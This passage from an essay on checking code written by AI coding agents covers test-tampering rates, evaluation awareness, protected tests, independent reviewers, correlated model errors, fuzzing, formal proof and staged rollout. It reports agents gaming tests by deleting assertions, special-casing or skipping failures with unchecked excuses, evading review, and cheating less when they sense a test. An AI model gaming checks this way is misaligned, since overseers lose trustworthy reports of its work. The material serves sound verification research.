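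*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reproduces the judge's instructions, which distinguish repairing a test from gaming it. If a test fails because its sample data lacks a field, adding the field counts as a repair, but deleting the failed assertion counts as gaming. Monitor evasion also includes skipped reviews and merges without the required approval, so the rate of test tampering must be lower than the 1.9%.

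At a rate of 1.9%, a team that runs 50 sessions a day would have about one severe case a day. But nearly half of the severe evasion cases came from one user, whose projects had unusually detailed rules about review. More rules give an agent more to break, and many sessions had no check that an agent could evade. The rate for a team with strict CI could therefore be higher than 1.9%, though it could also be close to zero, as it was in Transluce's own traffic. Zhang doesn't establish why the two collections differ, but they may have had different models, tasks or users.

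### Why laboratory and field rates differ

GPT-5 cheated on more than half of ImpossibleBench's conflicting SWE-bench tasks, while fewer than one in fifty public sessions contained a severe case. These figures are compatible because every ImpossibleBench task includes a test that contradicts it. For example, if agents cheated in half of the cases where a test contradicts the task, and one session in 25 contained such a test, 2% of sessions would involve cheating. Nobody has measured how often agents meet an impossible test in real work. OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench suggest that tests that reject correct code are not rare, though those tests were used to judge solutions they had not been written for.

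Even among benchmarks, how often a model cheats depends heavily on the opportunity it has. Luo and colleagues cite an analysis in which o3 hacked 30.4% of its runs on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another, possibly because the first set let the model see how it would be scored. In their own audit, Claude Fable 5 had violations on 73% of the tasks it passed in SWE-Bench Pro and 1.5% of those it passed in Terminal-Bench.

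Different counting methods also widen the gap. ImpossibleBench counts every pass, however harmless, whereas Zhang's percentages include only severe cases provable from the transcript. Agents often skipped a failing test and said the failure was unrelated or pre-existing. As in *FEATUREARC*, they seldom checked, and without the codebase the judge usually couldn't tell if they were right.

All of this makes laboratory rates higher than field rates, but a model that recognises a test may also behave better in the laboratory than at work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in environments built to tempt a model into cheating. It cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best. In one environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat, adding a line that said this was a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced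 cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a couple of days on this work and calls it tentative.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, raises the same problem with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, the model's internal states suggested that it took the situation for a test and let this influence a substantive choice. cheema objects that the card barely estimates how this changed the model's behaviour. Until someone does, a low cheating rate in a system card is weaker evidence about ordinary work than it looks.

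### Protecting the tests

The easiest protection to add is a better instruction. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. All four forbade the agent to modify the tests, but with the two loosest, GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time. The strictest also told the agent to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description, and not to force the code to pass. It reduced cheating to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. Strict instructions helped much less on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, where the cheating rate fell from 66% to 54% for GPT-5 and from 55% to 50% for Claude Opus 4.1.

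Letting the agent ask for a person was more effective there. In the standard set-up, an agent could submit up to ten times and saw which tests it had failed after each unsuccessful attempt. When it could instead end the task by asking for a person, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though both did slightly worse on normal tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. In the shop, an agent that found a contradiction between the voucher rule and an old test would leave the pull request open with a question. Somebody would then have to answer it, which takes far less time than reading the whole change.

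Instructions and exits still rely on the agent's cooperation, so a team can also make the test files read-only, or restore them from a trusted copy before the run that counts. In ImpossibleBench this stopped agents from passing by editing tests and didn't reduce their success on normal tasks. It helped most with models like Opus 4.1 that mainly cheated this way. The protection has to cover everything in the Qwen team's first two categories, including stored expected outputs, the test runner's settings and the CI configuration. Otherwise an agent that can't edit a test can still stop it from running. Sumner guarded against this by checking by hand that Bun's tests were really running.

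Read-only tests are awkward when the shop changes the threshold. One solution is to let the agent propose test changes separately and have a person approve them. Here, the person would see one changed line, from `== 0` to `== 5`, and would need to know only the shop's rule to judge the change. The team loses some of the time it saved by not reading code, but it can still leave the rest unread.

None of this stops an agent from writing code that fits the visible cases. Hiding the tests brought cheating in ImpossibleBench close to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the normal tasks because they no longer had feedback from the tests. A second model can also check for cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared such a judge with held-out tests and with a detector for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and held-out tests improved detection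 only slightly. Zhong and colleagues' model-based monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench problems, but only 42–65% on SWE-bench, where the programs are larger and the changes more complex.

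## Separating the judge from the author of the code

Making tests read-only stops an agent from editing them to make its code pass, but whoever wrote the tests may have made the same mistake as the agent. In the voucher example, an agent assumed that the unused 2 euros went towards shipping, so its test and its code both gave 3 euros. The usual remedy is to use a separate judge, such as a colleague, a second agent or another company's model. How much this helps depends on how often the judge and the author make the same mistake.

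Suppose the code's author and a separate tester each misread 10% of requirements. If their errors are independent, meaning that one misreading a requirement makes the other no more or less likely to misread it, both misread 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of requirements. But if the tester repeats the author's misreadings 60% of the time, 0.10 × 0.60 = 6% of requirements end up with wrong code and a test that approves it. Without a separate tester, the figure would be 10%, so an independent tester exposes 90% of the author's misreadings, while the tester who often repeats them exposes only 40%.

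Even the 1% is slightly too high, because two people can misread the same sentence differently, in which case the test fails and somebody looks into it.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers had a practical reason to study shared errors long before coding agents. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of a critical program from the same specification. The versions all run at once, and the system uses the majority's answer. Some engineers also proposed using two versions as test oracles for each other. Both ideas work well only if the versions rarely fail together.

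Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. In their experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

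Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, the students had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point lies between the other two and 0 if it lies at the end. More than one student forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. They didn't blame the specification, which an earlier project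 had helped to correct. Their experiment covered one small program, and most of the students had little professional experience.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs; if their failures had been independent, the expected number would be 115. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake: they needed the smallest circle that contains three points, but computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

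Switching tools didn't help much. Among pairs of failing programs from the same tool, 65% failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different tools. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. But one bad program caused more than half of the single programs' failures, and without it their average would have been about 173. Voting therefore protected well against an unusually bad program but less well against mistakes that many programs shared.

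### Shared errors among language models

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs by twelve models on 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the prompt or asking for an unconventional solution made hardly any difference, so a team that wants a more independent check should change the model first.

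Models often make the same mistakes outside programming too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. (The 60% in the earlier example counts every case where the author is wrong.) More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not make better judges of each other. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range among people is 0.1 to 0.3.

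### What the tester has read

A tester can also adopt the author's mistake by reading the code. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that a separate testing agent is less likely to share the builder's misunderstanding only if the agent doesn't absorb that misunderstanding from the builder's code, explanations or tests.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect with five mostly small models. They collected wrong programs that the models had written, excluding those with easily exposed faults, and asked the models for tests. Tests that a model wrote in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% when the model started a new conversation with only the task description.

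Giving the model both the code and the description was barely better than giving it the code alone. Having the model reason step by step or check its own tests didn't help either. The suites had similar coverage, and those written from the description weren't larger, so the difference probably lies in the assertions. These can repeat the code's mistake, as with the web shop's old `>` bug.

So a team can gain some independence with little effort by having a new session write the tests from the specification, but even those tests missed three-quarters of the faults. Some of the misses may have occurred because the new session misread the specification in the same way as the session that wrote the code, and others are faults that any tester could have overlooked.

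These results seem to conflict with Yao and colleagues' audits, in which agents found most faults by reading the submitted patches, but those agents already had a list of requirements. Reading the code helps someone looking for violations of a known rule, but it is a poor way to learn the rule.

### StrongDM's scenarios and copied services

StrongDM's team built its method around a separate judge. Its checks, which it calls scenarios, each describe a complete task from the user's point of view, and the team often stores them outside the codebase. For software that manages access, a scenario might describe a new employee who asks in Slack for a shared folder, gets her manager's approval, and can then open only that folder.

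Running thousands of these scenarios against the real Slack would exceed its usage limits, so the team had agents build working copies of six services, including Slack, Google Drive and the login service Okta. According to Willison, an agent received a service's public documentation and wrote a program that imitated it. Simulated employees then used the copies around the clock. McCarthy says this lets the team run thousands of scenarios per hour and test failures that would be dangerous on a live service.

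The copies could also share an error with the product. If an agent misread Slack's documentation in the same way when writing both, the product would work with the copy but fail with the real Slack. Jay Taylor, who created the copies, partly guarded against this by requiring the copies to work with popular public client libraries, which programmers use to connect to the real services. Those libraries don't depend on the agents' reading of the documentation.

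The team measures "satisfaction", the share of all observed runs that would probably satisfy the user, instead of pass or fail, and a language model can judge the runs. StrongDM's software contains AI components, so two good runs may produce different text, and a test that requires exact text would reject one of them. But a high satisfaction score can hide a serious fault. If 980 of 1,000 runs are satisfactory, the other 20 might contain clumsy messages, or they might give strangers access to private folders. A rule that nobody may open a folder without permission needs a separate check that allows no exceptions.

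McCarthy's announcement doesn't report satisfaction scores, how often the judging model agreed with people, how closely the copies matched the real services, or how many faults reached customers. Outsiders can inspect some of the software, which the team published, including about 32,000 lines of code for a store of AI conversations. The announcement is therefore good evidence that three engineers could build such a system in a few months, but it provides little evidence of the quality of what the system produces.

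Willison compares the hidden scenarios to an outside testing team, which he considers expensive but very effective. Apart from the use of unreviewed code for security, his main reservation is the price. McCarthy suggests that a team should spend at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI usage, or about $20,000 a month. Willison finds the method far less interesting if it costs that much.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the same kind of technology writes the code and decides whether it works, whereas a human tester would bring different assumptions. Knight and Leveson's results weaken this contrast somewhat, since people share blind spots too. The commentary's legal objection doesn't depend on the contrast. No standard defines a sufficient satisfaction score, so even a customer who knows exactly how StrongDM tested a product can't judge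 whether the testing was enough. If the product lets an intruder in, it is unclear whether the engineers, the model's provider or StrongDM would be liable.

### How hidden tests leak

McCarthy likens the scenarios to a holdout set, the data that machine-learning researchers keep back to measure a finished model. But he also says the scenarios drive the agents until their work converges, which suggests that the agents see the results and try again. If so, they can learn a little about the hidden tests from each result.

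Suppose a hidden test checks an 8-euro order with a 10-euro voucher, and an agent learns only whether its code passed. The agent submits code that charges 3 euros and fails. It tries 0 and fails again, then tries 5 and passes. It has found the right amount without seeing the test, but it may have done so with a special case that is wrong for other vouchers.

Retrying is risky even if the agent learns nothing from its failures. Say a wrong program has a 5% chance of passing the hidden tests. If an agent submits 20 different wrong programs, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A team that sees only the final pass would not know about the failed attempts.

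One solution is to divide the hidden tests into two sets. The agent gets results from one set while it works, and the team runs the other set once, when the agent has finished. If the program fails and the agent uses that result to continue working, the team needs new tests for the next final check. The team should also record the number of attempts, because a pass on the first attempt is better evidence than a pass on the twentieth.

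### AI reviewers

A second model can also read the code instead of testing it. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a service in which several agents look for bugs in a pull request, check each other's findings and post the ones they confirm. The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% before the company used the service to 54% by March 2026. The service reported at least one finding on 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines. Reviews take about 20 minutes and usually cost $15 to $25.

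Anthropic adds that its engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That is encouraging, but the figure also stays low if engineers ignore doubtful comments without marking them. None of these numbers measures how many bugs the reviewers miss. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarises research in which earlier critic models caught more bugs than unaided people but also invented some. In that research, people working with a critic invented fewer bugs than the critic did alone.

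In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code team described its own review process. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) objected that every AI reviewer in it was Claude, so five votes could share one blind spot. In paddo's own projects, models from other companies had reviewed changes that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of these 51 reviews found at least one serious bug, such as a refund counted twice. About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong.

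paddo calls these numbers rough. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, one large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews, and some of the bugs entered the code after Claude's review. The comparison also needs a control, because a second review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) included that control. It used 30 modules, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. However, this pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from the difference between the models. A small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing itself.

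*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a second model can even make code worse. One model wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, and a reviewer then corrected each solution without running it. The table shows how many of the final programs passed the hidden tests.

| Author | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
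| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

As a reviewer, GPT-5.5 improved its own solutions but made Claude's worse. Claude's review raised GPT-5.5's result by 18 points, though Claude scored slightly higher writing the solutions alone. A reviewer that only comments would do less damage than one that rewrites the code, but the damage could be just as great if the author accepts every comment.

### Weak reviewers and strong agents

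If the best available model writes the code, any other model that reviews it will probably be weaker. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, tested whether older or smaller models could judge 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to solve SWE-bench issues. Of these, 101 had failed the official hidden tests, most often because something was missing.

One issue asked Django to reject any value other than true or false in a certain kind of search. The agent's patch checked for this with `not in (True, False)` and included a new test, but in Python `1 == True`, so the number 1 still got through. The patch looks right to anyone who doesn't think of that rule. In a smaller set of 32 attempts, nine patches had left something out, and a reviewer model with 8 billion parameters, given only the diff, accepted all nine. The stronger GPT-4.1, given an organised list of requirements and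 possible omissions, caught 91% of the faulty patches in that set but also rejected 86% of the good ones.

When given the official test results, GPT-4.1 and one other reviewer classified all of 122 further attempts correctly. But those results had also defined which patches counted as correct, so this mainly shows that the reviewers could read test results. Guo and colleagues then replaced the official tests with model-written tests, keeping only those that failed on the old code, and left undecided cases to the small reviewer. This system caught 76% of the faulty patches but also rejected 66% of the good ones.

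A pass on one of the generated tests was weak evidence that a patch was correct, since 30% of passing patches were correct, compared with 26% of all patches in this part of the study. A failure was slightly more informative, since 82% of failing patches were faulty, compared with 74% overall. A small reviewer can therefore act on a decisive test, but a team without such a test can't make up for the lack by adding reviewers.

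A team that uses AI reviewers must also keep the code's author from approving it. Anthropic's service leaves approval to a person. The company's *AI in the PR review loop* recommends naming human owners for every part of the code, cancelling an approval when new edits arrive, and keeping the owners' credentials away from agents. Without these rules, an agent could get a harmless change approved and then add to it, or approve the change itself under a colleague's name.

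## Fuzzing, property-based testing and formal proof

Besides adding reviewers, a team can strengthen premise 2 by checking a program on far more inputs than anyone could list, or by proving something about all of them. Suppose an agent writes this function so that the web shop can list prices from lowest to highest:

```
def sort_prices(prices):
    if not prices:
        return []
    pivot = prices[0]
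    smaller = [p for p in prices if p < pivot]
    larger = [p for p in prices if p > pivot]
    return sort_prices(smaller) + [pivot] + sort_prices(larger)
```

The function uses the first price as a pivot, sorts the smaller and larger prices in the same way, and joins the three parts. The agent's test, `assert sort_prices([30, 10, 20]) == [10, 20, 30]`, passes. But the function keeps only one copy of each price, so it returns `[10, 20]` for `[10, 10, 20]`.

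### One function, three methods

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Many fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and vary it to reach more. Here a fuzzer could soon find that the function crashes if one of the prices is missing. It would not report the lost prices, because the function loses them without crashing.

In property-based testing, a tool also generates the inputs, but the tester states what must be true of every result. The Python library Hypothesis works like this:

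```
@given(lists(integers()))
def test_sort_prices(prices):
    result = sort_prices(prices)
    assert is_ordered(result)
    assert Counter(result) == Counter(prices)
```

The first assertion checks that the output is in order. The second checks that each price occurs as many times in the output as in the input. Hypothesis soon generates a list with a repeated number, and the second assertion fails. The tool then simplifies the list for as long as the test keeps failing, and reports something like `[0, 0]`. Nobody had to work out the right answer for any of the lists, which avoids part of the oracle problem.

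A formal proof covers every possible list. A person or a model writes the argument in a language that lets a program check each step. For this function, the writer assumes that it sorts every list shorter than a given length without losing anything, then shows that it does the same for lists of that length. The prices smaller and larger than the pivot form shorter lists, so the assumption applies to them. Every smaller price ends up before the pivot and every larger one after it, so the joined list is in order.

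The proof must also show that the three parts together contain everything in the original list. It fails at this step because a second copy of the pivot is left out of all three parts. If the agent changes the sixth line to `larger = [p for p in prices[1:] if p >= pivot]`, the checker accepts the proof. If an extra line gave a wrong result only for a price of 3172, the tests on random lists would probably miss it, but the proof would fail.

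### A specification that an empty list satisfies

The checker compares the program with whatever specification it receives. If that says only "the output is in order", the following function is correct:

```
def sort_prices(prices):
    return []
```

A function that always returns an empty list meets the ordering requirement, because an empty list has no two prices in the wrong order. The checker would accept a proof that the function meets this requirement, and the property-based test would also pass if it contained only the first assertion, which checks the order. Also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input rules the function out. Together, the two properties allow exactly one result for each list of prices.

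Gaps like this are harder to see in larger programs. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, recalls an agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data, and still passed the tests. Lorica also describes lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents wrote in the proof language Lean. Its developers proved that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that leaves the data unchanged also has this property, though it compresses nothing.

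### What random inputs and inferred properties find

Fuzzers still find faults in programs that people have fuzzed for years. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared two tools that Google runs on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that executes JavaScript. In six months, a fuzzer found 37 vulnerabilities and a system based on a language model found 45, with an overlap of 25%. The method used to get the 25% figure tends to underestimate the overlap, and separate experiments estimated it at roughly 60%. Even at 60%, a team using only one of the tools would have missed many vulnerabilities.

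Faults like the lost prices, which break a rule without causing a crash, need another approach. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tests four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest methods worked best.

An agent can also propose the properties. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe an agent they built that infers what should be true of a piece of code, then tests whether those properties hold on generated inputs. It found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, among the most widely used Python packages for numerical work. The researchers validated the findings extensively by hand before reporting them, so the method still needed human judgement.

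### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, formal proof took far too much work for ordinary software. The usual example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that its verification, finished in 2009, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed the kernel, counts 7,500 lines of verified C code, so there are about 27 lines of proof for each line of code.

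In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, published proofs about far more code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in their compiled form. The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, so they already had small test programs that pass a fuzzer's data to the library. Claude had to prove for every input what the fuzzer had checked only for the inputs it tried.

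EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for 239 fuzz-test programs, that any input under 64 MB leads to a normal exit, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Claude wrote the proofs for the proof assistant Rocq, and its kernel, the part that checks proofs, confirmed them. The work took a few weeks.

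A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), says that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One bug was in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, where certain inputs made the program write past the end of the memory set aside for them. Some of the proofs therefore apply to a repaired version, which users have to install to benefit. For some other test programs, Claude wrote a specification but could not prove that the code met it.

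The guarantee also depends on a simplified model of a computer. The proofs assume a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory, a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most people run these libraries on other processors, where the compiled code is different.

The speed looks less extraordinary because most of the new proofs show only that a library doesn't fail in certain ways, whereas the seL4 proof shows that the kernel always does what its specification requires. The same kind of limited proof could be written for the version of `sort_prices` that returns an empty list. But seL4's developers spent several years verifying one program, and Claude dealt with more than a hundred that nobody had designed for verification.

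According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the compression format zlib follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that this matches a formal description of how standard Python behaves. The project team then ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both Claude's interpreter and standard Python. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining programs, around 850, were known edge cases. These tests were needed because the proof could not show whether the formal description was accurate, which can only be checked by running standard Python.

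### How often models write the wrong specification

If agents write the specifications as well as the proofs, a team needs to know how often the specifications are right. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. For each problem, the agent had to write only the specification, stating which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct for them.

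Their example is a search for the first position of a number in a sorted list. A specification that requires only that the number be at the reported position is too weak, because in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 it would accept the position of the third 20. Another faulty specification treats a list as valid only if each number is larger than the one before, so a program proved against it could do anything with a list that contains repeats.

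Agarwal and colleagues turned each specification into a program and ran it on known cases. Many of the cases came from "hacks", inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's solutions. On average, a problem had 158 cases that its specification should accept and 76 that it should reject.

| Model | Accepted every valid case | Also rejected every invalid case |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
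| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

Nearly a fifth of GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted everything they should but also accepted something invalid. The model could often solve problems it had specified incorrectly. It solved 153 of 187 such problems when asked for an ordinary Python program. When it checked its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that were wrong. The agents had $2.50 and 75 minutes for each problem, and stronger models have appeared since the study came out in May, so the failure rates are probably lower now.

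A report that a program has been "verified" may mean very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an existing system in which a model writes programs in the verification language Dafny, using Claude Opus 4.7 as the model. For one set of problems, the checker accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those accepted contained no claim about their results. The checker had confirmed other properties, such as that the programs finish. The example in the system's prompt also lacked such a claim, so the result reflects the set-up more than the model.

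Vempaty and colleagues then used their own system, which rejects a program unless its proof refers to a separate specification. Between 11% and 15% of the proved programs still failed hidden tests. The most likely cause is a specification that misses part of the task, although faulty tests or translation errors could explain some of the failures.

Seeing faulty code doesn't seem to help a model specify the right behaviour. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave three models a requirement and a program that violated it. Each model wrote a correct specification only about a quarter of the time.

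In *claimcheck*, Amster and Baker (2026) propose a way to find such errors. One model translates the formal specification back into plain English without seeing the original requirement, and another compares the translation with the requirement. For the sorting function, the first model would translate the weak specification as "the output is in order", and the comparison should reveal that the specification doesn't require the output to contain the original prices.

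### Reading the specification instead of the code

Supporters of proof accept that a person must still read the specification, but the proof checker checks the code against it. The two properties of `sort_prices` are shorter than the function and easier to judge, and they stay the same if an agent replaces the function with a faster one. Lorica, after interviewing Lean's creator Leo de Moura, suggests that proof could speed up development, because agents could optimise code freely as long as they proved that the new version still had the required properties.

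Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to specifications and assumptions. Their employer sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying that this work needs experts, but the results from *Verus-SpecGym* support their view.

*The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) revisits objections that Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised in the 1970s. The three computer scientists argued that mathematicians trust a proof because colleagues read and discuss it, and that nobody would do this with long, dull proofs about programs. Proof checkers have largely resolved that objection, since nobody has to read Rocq's 180 million lines. But the three also pointed out that people's requirements start out informal, and it is still true that no proof can cover the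 step from what people want to the formal specification.

A specification can be as long as the code. For the shop's shipping fee, it would set the fee at 0 from 50 euros upwards and 5 otherwise, which just repeats the function. Long specifications also contain mistakes. Slides by NICTA (2009), the Australian institute where researchers verified seL4, list 160 bugs that the verification found in the C code and about 150 in the specification. The proof work exposed those 150, which is a point in its favour, but experts had made these mistakes and a reader might well have missed them.

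Tested properties and formal proofs can leave out whole concerns, such as speed or security. The two properties of `sort_prices` don't limit its running time, so a function that tried every possible order until it found the right one would satisfy them, even though twenty different prices have about 2.4 quintillion orders. Trustworthy Systems explains that its proof about information leaks in seL4 does not cover timing channels, through which one program can learn another's secrets by measuring how long operations take.

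Every proof also depends on assumptions about what the program runs on. By default, Python stops a program after about 1,000 nested calls, so even the corrected `sort_prices` crashes on a few thousand prices that are already in order. A proof that treats the function as pure mathematics would not reveal this. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists correct hardware, correct management of the processor's caches, and about 1,200 lines of start-up code that the proof leaves out.

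*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent fuzzed lean-zip more than 105 million times. The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find one in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program uses. It also found a crash in lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file was enough to trigger either. The proofs held up very well where they applied, but a team that had stopped testing because of them would have missed both faults.

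### Where proof is practical

In late 2026, proof suits small, stable components that have a precise standard and whose failure would do serious harm. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* names cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems as established uses. The Anthropic project extends the list to existing libraries that read untrusted files, at least for crashes and memory errors. Blockchain software is another candidate, since a mistake can lose money irreversibly. Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that verifying critical parts of the Monad blockchain exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed.

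A team can also use formal verification to look for bugs without finishing a proof. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 restate one of Anthropic's software kits in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests with fixes, though Tolmach and Klaus point out that this doesn't show the remaining code is correct. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about proof but warns that people mean very different things by "formally verified", so a customer should ask which property was proved and under which assumptions.

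Large systems are still difficult to verify formally. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* predicts that this will remain true for some time, even if AI makes specifications and proofs cheaper, and that organisations will be slow to adopt verified code.

Most of the web shop doesn't meet these conditions, because its rules change often and their specification would largely repeat the code. Property-based testing suits it better. One property to test is that a voucher never makes an order more expensive. The first version of the voucher code violated this because it calculated shipping from the reduced price. A customer with 50 euros of goods would have paid 54 euros with a 1-euro voucher, but only 50 without it. A tool that tried many combinations would probably have found such an order. A person or an agent would still have had to suggest the property, but that takes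 only common sense about vouchers and no knowledge of the code.

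## Staged rollout and production monitoring

Tests and proofs miss some faults, and premise 4 is that somebody notices those faults and undoes them easily. To make this more likely, a team can release a change to a few users first and compare their results with everyone else's. If something goes wrong, the team switches the change off before most users encounter it.

### From 1% of customers to all of them

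Suppose an agent has rewritten the web shop's voucher code and every test passes. The shop has grown, and its servers now handle a million requests a day, where a request is anything a customer's browser asks for, such as a page or a payment. The team puts the new code behind a feature flag, a setting that decides which version each customer gets while the program runs:

```
def total_for(customer, goods, voucher):
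    if in_rollout("new-vouchers", customer):
        return new_total(goods, voucher)
    return old_total(goods, voucher)
```

The team sets a percentage for the flag in a database outside the program, starting at 1. The function `in_rollout` turns the flag's name and the customer's number into a number from 0 to 99, and returns true if that number is below the percentage. The same customer always gets the same result, so nobody switches between versions from one page to the next.

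A canary release does much the same with whole servers. The team installs the new version on a few of them and directs a small part of the traffic there. Google's *Canarying Releases* calls this part of the service the canary and the rest the control. In its example, a faulty version fails on 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so 1% of all requests fail. This protects most users, but it also makes the fault hard to see in the overall error rate, so the monitoring system has to show each version's error rate separately. If the canary's rate is much higher than the control's, the system can pause the release, alert a person, or roll everyone back to the old version.

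Google recommends comparing at most a dozen measures, chosen to reflect problems users would notice, such as failed requests and slow responses. Processor use is a poor choice because it can rise without affecting anyone. Engineers who get too many false alarms may start to ignore the canary or switch it off. A canary run at three in the morning also won't reveal a fault that slows the shop only under heavy load.

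The shop therefore stays at 1%, 10% and 50% for a full day each before it gives the new code to everyone. After that, it has no control group. It can still compare this week with last week, but a sale or a holiday could also explain any difference.

To roll back, the team sets the percentage to 0, and the next request uses the old code. This is easy only if the old code can work with data the new code has saved. If the new version stores vouchers in a format the old version can't read, customers with half-finished orders will get errors after the rollback.

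Feature flags can also cause problems. Google Cloud (2025) reports that a configuration change mistakenly disabled one in May 2025, and parts of its computing service had problems for 8 hours and 42 minutes. Each flag also doubles the number of possible versions of the program, so ten flags allow 1,024 combinations, and a test suite normally runs only a few of them.

### What 10,000 clean requests show

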